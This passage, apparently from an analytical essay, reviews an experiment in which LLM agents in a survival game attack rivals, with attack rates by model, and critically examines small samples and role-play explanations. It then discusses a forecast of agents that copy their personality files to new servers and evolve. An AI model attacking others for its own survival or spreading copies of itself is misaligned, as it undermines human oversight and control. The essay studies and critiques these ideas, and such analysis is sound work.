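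| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

In a third experiment, the agents were told to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, all the models except GPT-4o-mini did so every time. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku complied in 33% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time.

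Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of genuine survival instincts, but this seems too strong. The prompt lists dying, killing and reproducing among the rules and options, so an agent could be continuing the kind of story it has been given. Milder wordings of the attack option did produce similar behaviour, however. The researchers interpret the drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the game prompt as a sign that it had taken the original threat seriously, but the drop could equally mean that the model acts out whatever role the prompt suggests. The samples were also tiny. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's drop would be from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

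The study also can't show that competition favours survival behaviour. The agents reproduced, but the paper describes no inherited differences for selection to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the survival-oriented reasoning in human writing.

That explanation applies to the first part of the claim, about who gets uploaded. If a company rebuilt a dead person by training a model on writing by people in general and then on that person's letters, the result might defend its own existence because people generally do, even if the letter-writer had been at peace with dying. It would be hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the person and how much from everyone else.

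### Personality files that could spread

Some newer agents could combine behaviour learned from human text with inherited differences. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents on top of a language model. Each agent is distinguished from the others by a set of text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. An agent can reproduce by copying these files to another server and starting a new agent from them, without copying the language model, whose files might be a million times larger.

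These agents could meet all three conditions for natural selection. They can edit their own personality files, their copies inherit the edits, and some files may lead to more copying than others. Like uploads, they would pass on traits they acquired while running. The post predicts that if such agents start to spread on their own, they will become better at surviving and more inclined to spread, within the limits of the underlying model. This prediction resembles Hendrycks's argument about AI in general, but it specifies how traits would be inherited.

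The post gives less support to the idea of fixed goals. It predicts that the agents will split, combine and change freely while continuing to function, so there may be no clear boundary between one lineage and another.

So far this threat is a forecast, not an experimental result. The post says it is hard to separate fact from hype about whether such agents can support themselves financially. If they did spread, researchers could compare the files of successful and unsuccessful lineages. Traits that came from the shared language model would appear in both, while traits that selection favoured should become more common over time.
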